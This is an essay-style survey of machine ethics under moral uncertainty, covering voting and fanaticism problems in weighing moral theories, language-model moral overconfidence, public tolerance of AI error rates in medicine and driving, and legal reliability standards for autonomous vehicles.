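Voting avoids the need for a scale because it only requires a ranking of the options under each theory. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried it with answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a car with failed brakes should hit. They used 51,122 people who had answered all 13 of their dilemmas. For each person, they measured how often the choices fitted each of six moral principles. They then averaged the results and gave each principle a proportionate share of 100 seats in an imaginary parliament. In Borda voting, the version they favoured, each delegate gave an option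 1, 0 or −1 points. This seemed to work well on average, but the results depended heavily on how they had formulated the principles. For example, for the principle of saving the most years of life, they assumed that children were 10, older people were 60 and everyone would live to 85, so one child counted as much as three older people.

A person's choices also don't show which principle they believe in. Someone who saves five people instead of one may be trying to save the most lives, save the most years of life, or protect people who crossed legally. Kuilman and colleagues conclude that assigning probabilities to moral principles remains notoriously difficult, and that designers should be cautious about such voting until this and other problems are solved.

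### When an improbable theory decides everything

Even with a common scale, a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine the result if its values are extreme enough. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate this with a small firefighting robot in a burning building. A collapsed person is in the room on the right. There is a 50% chance that four people are in the room on the left, and the robot has time to help in only one room. A utilitarian theory favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people instead of one. A duty-based theory favours the person whom the robot can see is in danger:

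| | Utilitarian theory (0.99) | Duty-based theory (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99% confident in a theory under which it should go left. The duty-based theory favors right 9,000 times as strongly as the other theory favors left, so the robot would have to be about 99.99% confident in the other theory to go left. Szabo and colleagues prove that no matter how low we set a probability threshold, a theory below it can still dominate expected choiceworthiness if its values are large enough.

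Absolute duties are the extreme case. If a vehicle's makers are even 1% confident that such a duty exists and represent breaking it as an infinite loss, the average loss from proceeding is infinite too, and the vehicle can never be certain enough to proceed.

As one remedy, Szabo and colleagues propose leaving out the most extreme values at each end, up to a chosen share of the total probability, before calculating the average. If the robot leaves out 10% at each end, it ignores the duty-based theory and goes left. But this rule also depends on how we count theories. Suppose the vehicle's makers are 88% confident that animals do not matter and 12% confident in a single theory that they do. That theory is too probable to leave out, so proceeding is worth 0.88 − 0.12 × 20 = −1.52 and the vehicle should brake. If the makers instead divide the 12% equally among 12 theories that give the hedgehog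 roughly the same value, the rule leaves out ten of them. Proceeding is then worth about 0.88 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.48, and the vehicle should drive on.

Their other proposal is to use the median value of each option, so that no theory with a probability below one half can dominate. They acknowledge that any theory with a probability above one half then determines the choice, however much is at stake according to the others. In the hedgehog example, the median gives the same result as My Favourite Theory.

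It is hard to find a rule that avoids fanaticism without also preventing reasonable caution. Braking for a hedgehog because there is a 10% chance that its life matters seems sensible, but the same calculation sends the robot to the right. Zanetti suggests comparing theories in several ways and choosing an option that does well enough under a reasonable range of those comparisons. An option that comes out best only because an improbable theory gives it an enormous value will usually fail this test, since its score depends heavily on the scale used to compare the theories. People can also be unsure which of these rules is correct, and Weatherson thinks the resulting regress is fatal to the whole project. A machine's makers still have to settle on a rule, and they can publish it.

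### Programs that apply several theories

In 2021, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built an early system of this kind using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. As Kolker and colleagues describe it, each theory has a probability and a limited supply of votes to use over the steps of a task. This limit should make it harder for a theory to win every vote just by using enormous numbers. But the system still had to represent each theory's preferences as utilities, which suits a theory that scores outcomes better than one that only permits or forbids acts.

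Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, avoided this requirement by programming a procedure of Hansson's, which judges a decision by imagining how it would look afterwards. The program works as follows:

1. It takes a list of the available acts, with the possible outcomes of each act and their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, it creates an argument that the act leading to it was acceptable.
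3. It compares this outcome with each outcome of the other acts. The argument fails if, according to some theory, another outcome was better and the act leading to it also had better prospects at the time of the decision.
4. It chooses an act with no failed arguments. If there is none, it chooses the act with the highest total probability of outcomes whose arguments survive.

They tested the program on an automated library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the library's records show that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book. Recommending it would help the student but would use the other students' data without their consent. The student has a 60% chance of using a recommended book. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it. If the library recommends the book, there is a 5% chance that the others find out.

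The student's overall chance of passing is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 with a recommendation and 0.3 without one. The program recommended the book when only passing counted. It also did so when the harm from the others finding out equalled the benefit of passing, which lowers the expected value of a recommendation to 0.49. When the harm was five times as large, the expected value fell to 0.29, just below 0.3, and the program did not recommend the book. These results match expected utility. They must do so when the program uses a single theory that scores outcomes on one scale, because the act with the highest expected utility can never have a failed argument.

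The two methods can differ when there are several theories. In the last test, the program combined the value of passing with a rule against misusing data. Recommending the book breaks the rule whatever the outcome, so every argument for recommending it failed. The argument for keeping quiet fails only if the student fails, which has a 70% chance, so keeping quiet won by 0.3 to 0. It would still have won, by 0.01 to 0, if a student without a recommendation had only a 1% chance of passing. A rule that an act is certain to break can therefore dominate this procedure without any extreme numbers.

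The 2025 program extends the procedure to plans with many steps. It first calculates how well each plan is expected to do under each theory, and discards a plan if another does better under one theory and at least as well under the rest. It then lists every possible history, or sequence of events, under each remaining plan and compares the results as before. For each history, the program multiplies its probability by the number of successful objections to it, then adds up these products to get the plan's score. It chooses the plan with the lowest score. Users may rank one theory above another, in which case objections from the lower theory do not count against a plan that is better under the higher one.

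The main test was the case of Hal, who may take his neighbour Carla's insulin to save his own life. In a simple version lasting two hours, Hal has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. With each death counted as −10, waiting has an expected value of −8.4 and taking the insulin −5. A longer version covered 200 minutes in ten-minute steps and let Hal leave money for Carla:

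| What the program considered | Hal's plan | Score for objections |
|---|---|---|
| Both lives, ranked equally | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla's life ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's life ranked first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Both lives and a rule against stealing, ranked equally | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's life and a rule allowing theft with compensation, ranked above Carla's life | Take it and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

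Kolker and colleagues note that the objections partly subside when Hal can pay, with the score falling from 0.237 to 0.147. But in the last run they also ranked Carla's life below Hal's. That change alone lowers the score from 0.109 to 0 when there is no rule about stealing, so the fall doesn't show that compensation made the plan more acceptable.

The program took less than a tenth of a second for each of these runs, but its makers expect the time and memory it needs to grow exponentially, and recommend it for small problems. It also cannot represent a statement such as "90% sure that animals do not matter". In the hedgehog example, there is an objection to proceeding under one theory and to braking under the other, and both objections are certain to apply. If the theories rank equally, both options score 1, regardless of how probable each theory is or how much is at stake. A designer who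 entered two versions of the theory that animals matter would break the tie in favour of braking, so this method too depends on how we count theories.

### Sure of what, without an answer key

Every rule that weighs moral theories by probability needs someone to supply the probabilities. Engineers can check a vehicle's 0.99 probability estimates about the road against what was there, but nobody can do this for the claim that killing a hedgehog to save a few seconds is permissible. A statement that an act is "99% sure to be right" could therefore mean several things.

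A claim that a machine is 99% certain its decision is right might be only about the facts, with the moral theory taken for granted. Engineers can test this claim, but it leaves out the chance that the theory is wrong. Suppose a driverless vehicle is 99% sure of the facts, its makers are 90% sure of the theory, the two doubts are independent, and the act is right only if both the facts and the theory are correct. The probability that the act is right is then 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, and perfect sensors could raise it only to 0.9. If every plausible theory gives the same verdict, as with running over a person to save a few seconds, moral doubt makes no difference and better sensors can raise the probability further.

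The number might instead represent confidence in the moral verdict itself. We can check whether such numbers are consistent with one another and whether there are good arguments for them, but we cannot count how often the verdicts are right.

A machine might instead predict that 99 in 100 people would agree with its decision. Researchers can test this with a survey, but the result shows only what people think, and large majorities have been wrong about moral questions. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that developers cannot avoid moral theory by having machines follow people's combined judgements. Developers still have to decide whose judgements count, how to collect them and how to combine them, and these are moral decisions. If a platform asks whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked, injured child, its users may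 answer differently from historians, or from the woman who was photographed as a child.

Studies of language models mostly compare their answers with people's. In a 2024 study by Takemoto, described in the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models broadly shared the average preferences of people who took the Moral Machine survey. But the models expressed these preferences almost without exception, while people's answers were more mixed. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched human judgements in dilemmas where most people agreed, but did not reproduce the range of views where people disagreed.

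Newer models still seem to have the problem. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to different acts with the proportions of people who chose them. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models agreed with people's choices relatively often, but were overconfident. They scored 0.2 or less on a measure where lower figures indicate more confidence, compared with 0.6 for people.

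Allowing a model to be undecided is of limited help. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models choosing between patients who needed a transplant rarely expressed indecision even when they could. Training them on a small number of human decisions made them undecided more often, but not reliably in the same cases as people.

These comparisons don't prove that the models are too sure of their moral views. If 60% of people would give the kidney to one patient and 40% to another, each person may still be certain of their own answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* mentions the criticism that it is unfair to compare repeated answers from one model with single answers from many people. A fairer way to test the model's confidence would be to ask each person the same question several times, or to ask how sure they are. The comparison with a population is still relevant if a company uses one model to advise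 thousands of hospitals, because the model's judgement would then replace many people's different judgements.

A model's confidence might also be unstable. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how models respond to social pressure, such as being told that experts or most people hold a certain view. Among answers given with more than 90% confidence, measured vulnerability to pressure was 41.2% for moral questions and 19.3% for factual ones. This part of the study was exploratory and the statistical test covered only six models, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, high confidence in a moral answer is a weaker sign of a settled view than the same confidence in a factual one.

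This matters for any designer who wants to take the probabilities of moral theories from a language model. Suppose people are divided 80 to 20 about whether the vehicle may run over the hedgehog, and the designer thinks this split is a reasonable guide to each view's probability. Proceeding is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2, and the vehicle should brake. If the designer instead uses a model that assigns 0.99 to the majority view, proceeding is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79, and the vehicle drives on. The designer would have to justify that 0.99 with moral arguments, because the model's confidence is not evidence that the minority is wrong.

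## What people and rules accept

Machines already act on uncertain estimates, although nobody has settled which moral theory is correct. In practice, how uncertain they may be depends on what the public tolerates and the law allows. This accepted uncertainty can differ from acceptable uncertainty, the amount people would be justified in tolerating. A town might tolerate self-driving vehicles that fail to detect 1 in 20 wheelchair users, because nobody has published the figure. Another might reject self-driving vehicles because they seem strange, even if they are safer than its buses.

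### Why acceptance is not enough

Studies since the 1980s have shown that people consider more than total harm and total benefit when they judge risks. Van de Poel (2025) explains in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that they also care whether a risk is voluntary, who gets the benefits, how bad the worst outcome is, whether anyone can control or repair the damage, and how familiar the risk is. He considers voluntariness and the distribution of risks and benefits legitimate ethical concerns, but says it may be irrational, or even immoral, to take familiarity into account. A survey that reports only how many people accept a risk does not distinguish between these reasons. Residents have a moral complaint if they oppose driverless vehicles because nobody consulted them, but a much weaker one if they would accept the same danger from an ordinary car only because they are used to it.

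Surveys also leave people out. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) warns that policymakers who look only at social acceptance can overlook ethical problems, particularly when a risk crosses borders or affects later generations. He considers social acceptance and ethical acceptability mostly complementary.

Acceptance can still matter in itself, because consent can make a risk permissible. A passenger who knows how often a vehicle makes mistakes, and gets in anyway, has less to complain about than a pedestrian who never had a choice. But Hansson warned that requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would produce a "society of stalemates". Under such a rule, a single resident could keep all vehicles off the road.

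Other tests on van de Poel's list give conflicting results for the same vehicles. Suppose a driverless fleet would reduce yearly deaths in a region from 100 to 60. It would pass a test of total benefits but, if nothing can make up for a death, fail a test that permits only risks whose harm someone can reverse, repair or compensate. A third test forbids giving anyone arbitrary power over other people's safe options. The result depends on whether the company could, for example, make its vehicles pass closer to cyclists through a software update.

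Van de Poel objects to weighing tests by probability, as in the last section, when someone is unsure which is correct. In his example, a government chooses between no lockdown, a partial one and a full one during a pandemic. It is 50% confident in a theory that protects the most vulnerable, 30% in utilitarianism and 20% in a libertarian theory. He gives each option made-up values under each theory. Weighting these by the government's confidence gives each option's expected choiceworthiness, which is 31 for a full lockdown and 26 for each alternative. A voting rule that uses only each theory's ranking favours a partial lockdown, and a rule that avoids the worst score favours no lockdown. He thinks that a government owes its citizens moral reasons for such a decision, and that telling them to check the calculation would sound technocratic.

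A government could answer that its reasons are in the calculation, since protecting the vulnerable counted most. Van de Poel replies that the result mixes the strength of each reason with the government's confidence in the theory behind it, so nobody can tell how the reasons were weighed. This seems a good objection if the government publishes only the total, but a weaker one if it also publishes its values and probabilities. He would prefer officials to deliberate about the reasons directly and try to avoid any outcome that is unacceptable under a credible theory. He grants that sometimes no option will avoid such an outcome, and officials must then look for the least unacceptable one.

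### How people divide risks on the road

In his dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) tested whether people's judgements change abruptly once an outcome is no longer certain, as some critics of trolley cases had suggested. In three online studies that he ran with Matthias Uhl, 1,011 Americans each judged one case. In the standard trolley case, 92% would divert the trolley from five people towards one. When the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, 91% would still divert it. As that chance rose to 20%, 50% and then 80%, support fell gradually to 49%.

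The expected number of deaths explains part of this pattern. If the five have an 80% chance of escape, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as if the trolley is diverted, so an even split is unsurprising. But at 50%, expected deaths are 2.5 against 1, and people were still less willing to divert the trolley than in the standard case. Some of them must have cared about more than the expected number of deaths. They may have disliked trading possible deaths for a certain one.

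The results were almost the same when a driverless car had to pass close to either five road workers or one, with an accident probability of 1% or less. This is evidence that people's judgements do not change suddenly when harm is a risk rather than a certainty. It does not settle whether imposing a risk is a separate wrong, because both options endangered somebody.

In the preprint *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) studied ordinary driving. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move the car sideways in 99 steps. The chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. With five people on one side and one on the other, they moved it an estimated distance of about 9 steps farther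 from the larger group than when the numbers were equal. The estimate was about 8 steps when participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although moving off the middle raised their own risk.

Earlier studies of unavoidable crashes had found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but did not want to buy one. Researchers call this the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when they face only a risk of death rather than certain death. For example, someone may be far more willing to rescue a child from a burning building if they have a chance of surviving. But their participants did not have to buy the car or ride in it, so the result may also reflect how easy it is to be generous in a survey.

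The sample may also have skewed the results. The researchers began with 4,104 people and excluded the 56% who did not answer both comprehension questions about the task correctly. In the version with an empty self-driving car, people who solved a well-known arithmetic puzzle gave more weight to the number of passengers, so the excluded people might have given it less.

A larger study supports the main finding, though the same two researchers ran both studies. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of an accident against its probability instead of just minimising the probability, and the social dilemma disappeared. The German participants in the earlier study had given cyclists slightly more room than car passengers,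 but the later study found no country in which cyclists got a bonus beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify.

These preferences partly fit the threshold based on how bad each error would be, because people want more distance from a vehicle when a collision with it would kill more people. But they don't show how sure a vehicle must be before it proceeds, because the German participants knew only that the chance of a collision was very small, and they could not make the car stop.

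*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, a vehicle could either stay in its lane and brake hard or swerve, and either act could lead to a collision with another road user. Participants' preferences and moral judgements varied considerably with the probabilities of a collision when they knew them, and varied less when the probabilities were unknown. People seemed to treat staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected loss.

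Staying in the lane is a sensible default because it makes a vehicle easier for others to predict, and because swerving may endanger someone who was safe before. But if staying in the lane leads to a collision 40% of the time and swerving does so 20% of the time, a fleet that always stays in its lane will have 200 more collisions in every 1,000 such encounters than one that always swerves.

The second experiment suggests why a manufacturer might still choose the default of staying in the lane. Participants judged what a vehicle had done after learning that it had hit someone. The bad outcome and hindsight affected their view of staying in the lane less than their view of swerving. A company that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to program its vehicles to stay in their lane, even when swerving would injure fewer people.

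### How many errors people allow

When a hospital in Copenhagen introduced a program to diagnose arthritis from knee X-rays, the program misclassified the first patient. The team that had installed it was surprised by how sceptical its own members became. The team asked staff in the radiology department how often people, and then AI programs, may make mistakes on such X-rays. On average, the 44 respondents allowed people an error rate of 11.3% and AI 6.8% (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

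The researchers excluded one person who would have allowed people 30% and AI 80%. Including this answer would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, and shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. The survey was also small, always put people before AI in its questions, and took place in a single department whose staff knew a lot about AI.

If the hospital had enforced the 6.8% limit, it would have had to reject the program, which had made errors in 13% of cases in an earlier test. It would then have gone back to human readers, whose error rate on a similar task, measured against experts, was 10 to 14%. The hospital would have met the staff's stated standard for machines, but patients would not have received more accurate diagnoses.

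A stricter standard for machines could still be justified. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that approved medical programs usually cannot learn from their mistakes, so they give the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. An error that affects one kind of patient will therefore recur, whereas different doctors may make different errors. Lenskjold and colleagues also suggest that people forgive colleagues more easily because they like them. That may explain the staff's answers, but it doesn't give patients a reason to prefer the colleague's mistakes.

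Other surveys have found even stricter demands. According to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, researchers sent 1,000 people in Sweden, half of them physicians, a questionnaire in 2025 on how often an AI system could acceptably miss or misjudge a case, given how accurate healthcare is now. Many members of the public wanted it to miss no cases, while physicians accepted a small margin of error. Only 31% of the public and 45% of the physicians responded. In a survey of Australian dermatologists, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% said that an AI system's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard that almost every dermatologist would fail to meet.

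People can easily ask for no missed cases when the question doesn't mention what that would require. If 50 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, the only sure way to miss none of them is to send all 1,000 for further tests. Someone who understood this might accept a few missed cases, especially if the tests carried risks or delayed other patients' care.

Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, made by AI, used a method that forces people to make such trade-offs. Respondents ranked 13 ways of having an eye scan assessed. These varied in whether a person or an AI system read the scan first, how often errors occurred, how long the result took, and whether anyone checked it. From the rankings of 181 people, Clinton and colleagues calculated how much each factor mattered:

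| Factor | Share of importance |
|---|---|
| Error rate (5%, 10% or 20%) | 34.4% |
| Second reader (none, person or AI) | 33.6% |
| Waiting time (one, two or four days) | 21.1% |
| First reader (person or AI) | 10.9% |

Respondents had almost no preference between a person and an AI system as the first reader, and only slightly preferred a person as the second. Judging by the average scores, adding a human check made an option more attractive than cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% did. This could mean people value the check for its own sake. But if they took the stated error rate to be the first reader's alone, they may have valued the check because they expected the second reader to catch some of the errors.

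Comparing this with the Copenhagen survey suggests that much of the double standard may come from asking respondents directly about machines and people. A survey of radiology patients reported in AuntMinnie's *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader* fits this explanation. Asked directly, 67.2% would prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. The comparison is weak evidence because the surveys covered different diseases and groups. The people with eye disease had also volunteered through a charity's newsletter, and 193 of the 374 who started the survey did not finish it.

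How much safer a self-driving car must be than a human driver depends on which human driver people compare it with. Suppose that average drivers have 10 crashes over some distance and careful drivers have 6. A car that has 5 is twice as safe as the average driver but only slightly safer than a careful one. Someone who correctly believes that they drive better than most people may reasonably reject a car that is merely safer than the average driver.

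How safe people feel may have little to do with such figures. When the Lloyd's Register Foundation asked people around the world whether they would feel safe in a car without a human driver, only 46% said yes in Denmark, the most confident country. In the Philippines, 88% said no. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that data published by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, suggest much lower rates of injury and property damage than human benchmarks. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show whether the remaining risk falls on passengers or on people outside the vehicle. But if the figures are right, refusing driverless cars because they feel unsafe could leave people in greater danger.

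### What hypothetical questions cannot show

Krügel reviews several objections that philosophers have to basing decisions on such studies. Nyholm points out that ethics requires arguments for and against an option, while a survey collects only preferences. Lundgren adds that the preferences may be morally bad, for example racist. Most participants also have little experience of autonomous vehicles, and their attitudes may change once they have some.

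People may also accept a machine because they are mistaken about what it can do. In another of Krügel's studies, most of the 1,138 American participants believed that self-driving vehicles would be able to behave properly after a collision by stopping, calling the police and recording what had happened. Many such vehicles cannot reliably detect that they have hit someone, and regulations do not require them to. If people accept these vehicles because they expect them to stop, they have not accepted the vehicles as they actually are.

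Averaging people's answers can hide disagreement that a regulator needs to know about. If half the residents of a town would allow an error rate of 2% and half would allow 12%, the average is 7%, which the first half would find far too high. The average also gives everyone's answer the same weight, even if the errors would mostly harm one group.

People's answers to hypothetical questions are most useful for finding considerations that a designer has missed. The studies of everyday driving, for example, suggest that most people care how harmful a collision would be, which a vehicle that only minimises the chance of a collision does not take into account. Designers still have to ask whether people are right to care about this. Here they probably are, since a collision that kills five people is worse than one that kills one.

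### Three legal standards

The law also has to say how reliable a machine must be, and three well-known rules do this in different ways without giving a number:

| Rule | What it requires | Who fixes the level |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate level of accuracy" | The provider, which declares the system's accuracy, under the supervision of public authorities |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Ministers, through a statement of safety principles |
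| Law of war | In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian | Those who plan or decide on an attack |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from systems that the act classes as high-risk, and the EU postponed these duties in 2026. The word "appropriate" lets the required accuracy rise with the danger, which is an advantage over a fixed figure such as 0.99. But accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety, because a vehicle with covered cameras that always reports a clear road is right nearly every time. A provider that declares only overall accuracy doesn't disclose which errors its system makes. Someone must still decide how bad each kind of error is before calling any level of accuracy appropriate.

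*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN and EU approval rules for automated road vehicles require the absence of "unreasonable" risk, mostly meaning the risk of death or injury. Vehicles can meet this standard, but it leaves open which risks are reasonable. A German regulation is ambiguous, and in places seems to assume that a safe vehicle poses no risk at all, which is impossible for a moving vehicle. The review finds the British act the most consistent of these laws, although the act does not define risk or safety and leaves the details to later rules.

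The British standard of a careful and competent driver is more demanding than a comparison with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region, careful drivers would kill 50, and a driverless fleet would kill 60, the standard keeps the fleet off the road even though it would save 40 lives a year. A defender of the standard could answer that people outside the vehicle are entitled to careful driving from anyone who endangers them, and that a company with time to improve its product has less excuse than a tired driver.

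The standard also bases the acceptable level of uncertainty on what people accept. A vehicle that copies careful drivers makes the same trade-off they do between collisions and needless stops, whether or not anyone has defended it. Drivers rarely think in probabilities, so regulators would have to infer the required certainty from how people drive.

Regulators must also decide whether to compare total deaths or deaths in each kind of situation. Suppose careful drivers would kill 50 people a year, including 5 lying in the road, and a fleet of self-driving cars would kill 40, including 15 lying in the road. The fleet is safer overall but three times as dangerous to people lying in the road. A rule that compares only totals would permit the fleet, but a rule that compares each situation would not.

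The law of war sets a default for cases of doubt. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. An attacker with no evidence either way must therefore hold fire, and cannot benefit from having failed to look. A vehicle under a similar rule would have to treat every unclear object as a person until it had evidence to the contrary.

But the rule does not define "doubt". As with an absolute duty, forbidding every risk of error would rule out almost every attack, so a programmer who builds the rule into a weapon has to choose a threshold. A machine might meet even a threshold of 0.99 on little more evidence than how many fighters are in the area. A civilian there could object, like the spectator who had paid for his ticket, that the machine would have reached the same conclusion about anyone.

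Courts can also indirectly set how certain a machine must be by deciding who pays for its mistakes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* praises the British approach to this, in which an approved company takes responsibility for how a vehicle drives itself. Suppose the company must pay $1 million for each death and loses 10 cents of business for each needless stop. If it considers only its own costs, it will treat one death as equal to 10 million needless stops. If victims win only one claim in ten, the figure falls to 1 million. The company would then let its vehicles proceed with less certainty, even though a death is just as bad as before.

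A public authority that openly sets the required level of certainty could survey people on how many needless stops they would accept to prevent a death, provided it explained the consequences first. It should not treat a majority's answer as everyone's consent. If 95% of residents accept a vehicle that often fails to detect wheelchair users, most of them are accepting a risk to somebody else, and the wheelchair users can still demand to know why they should bear it.
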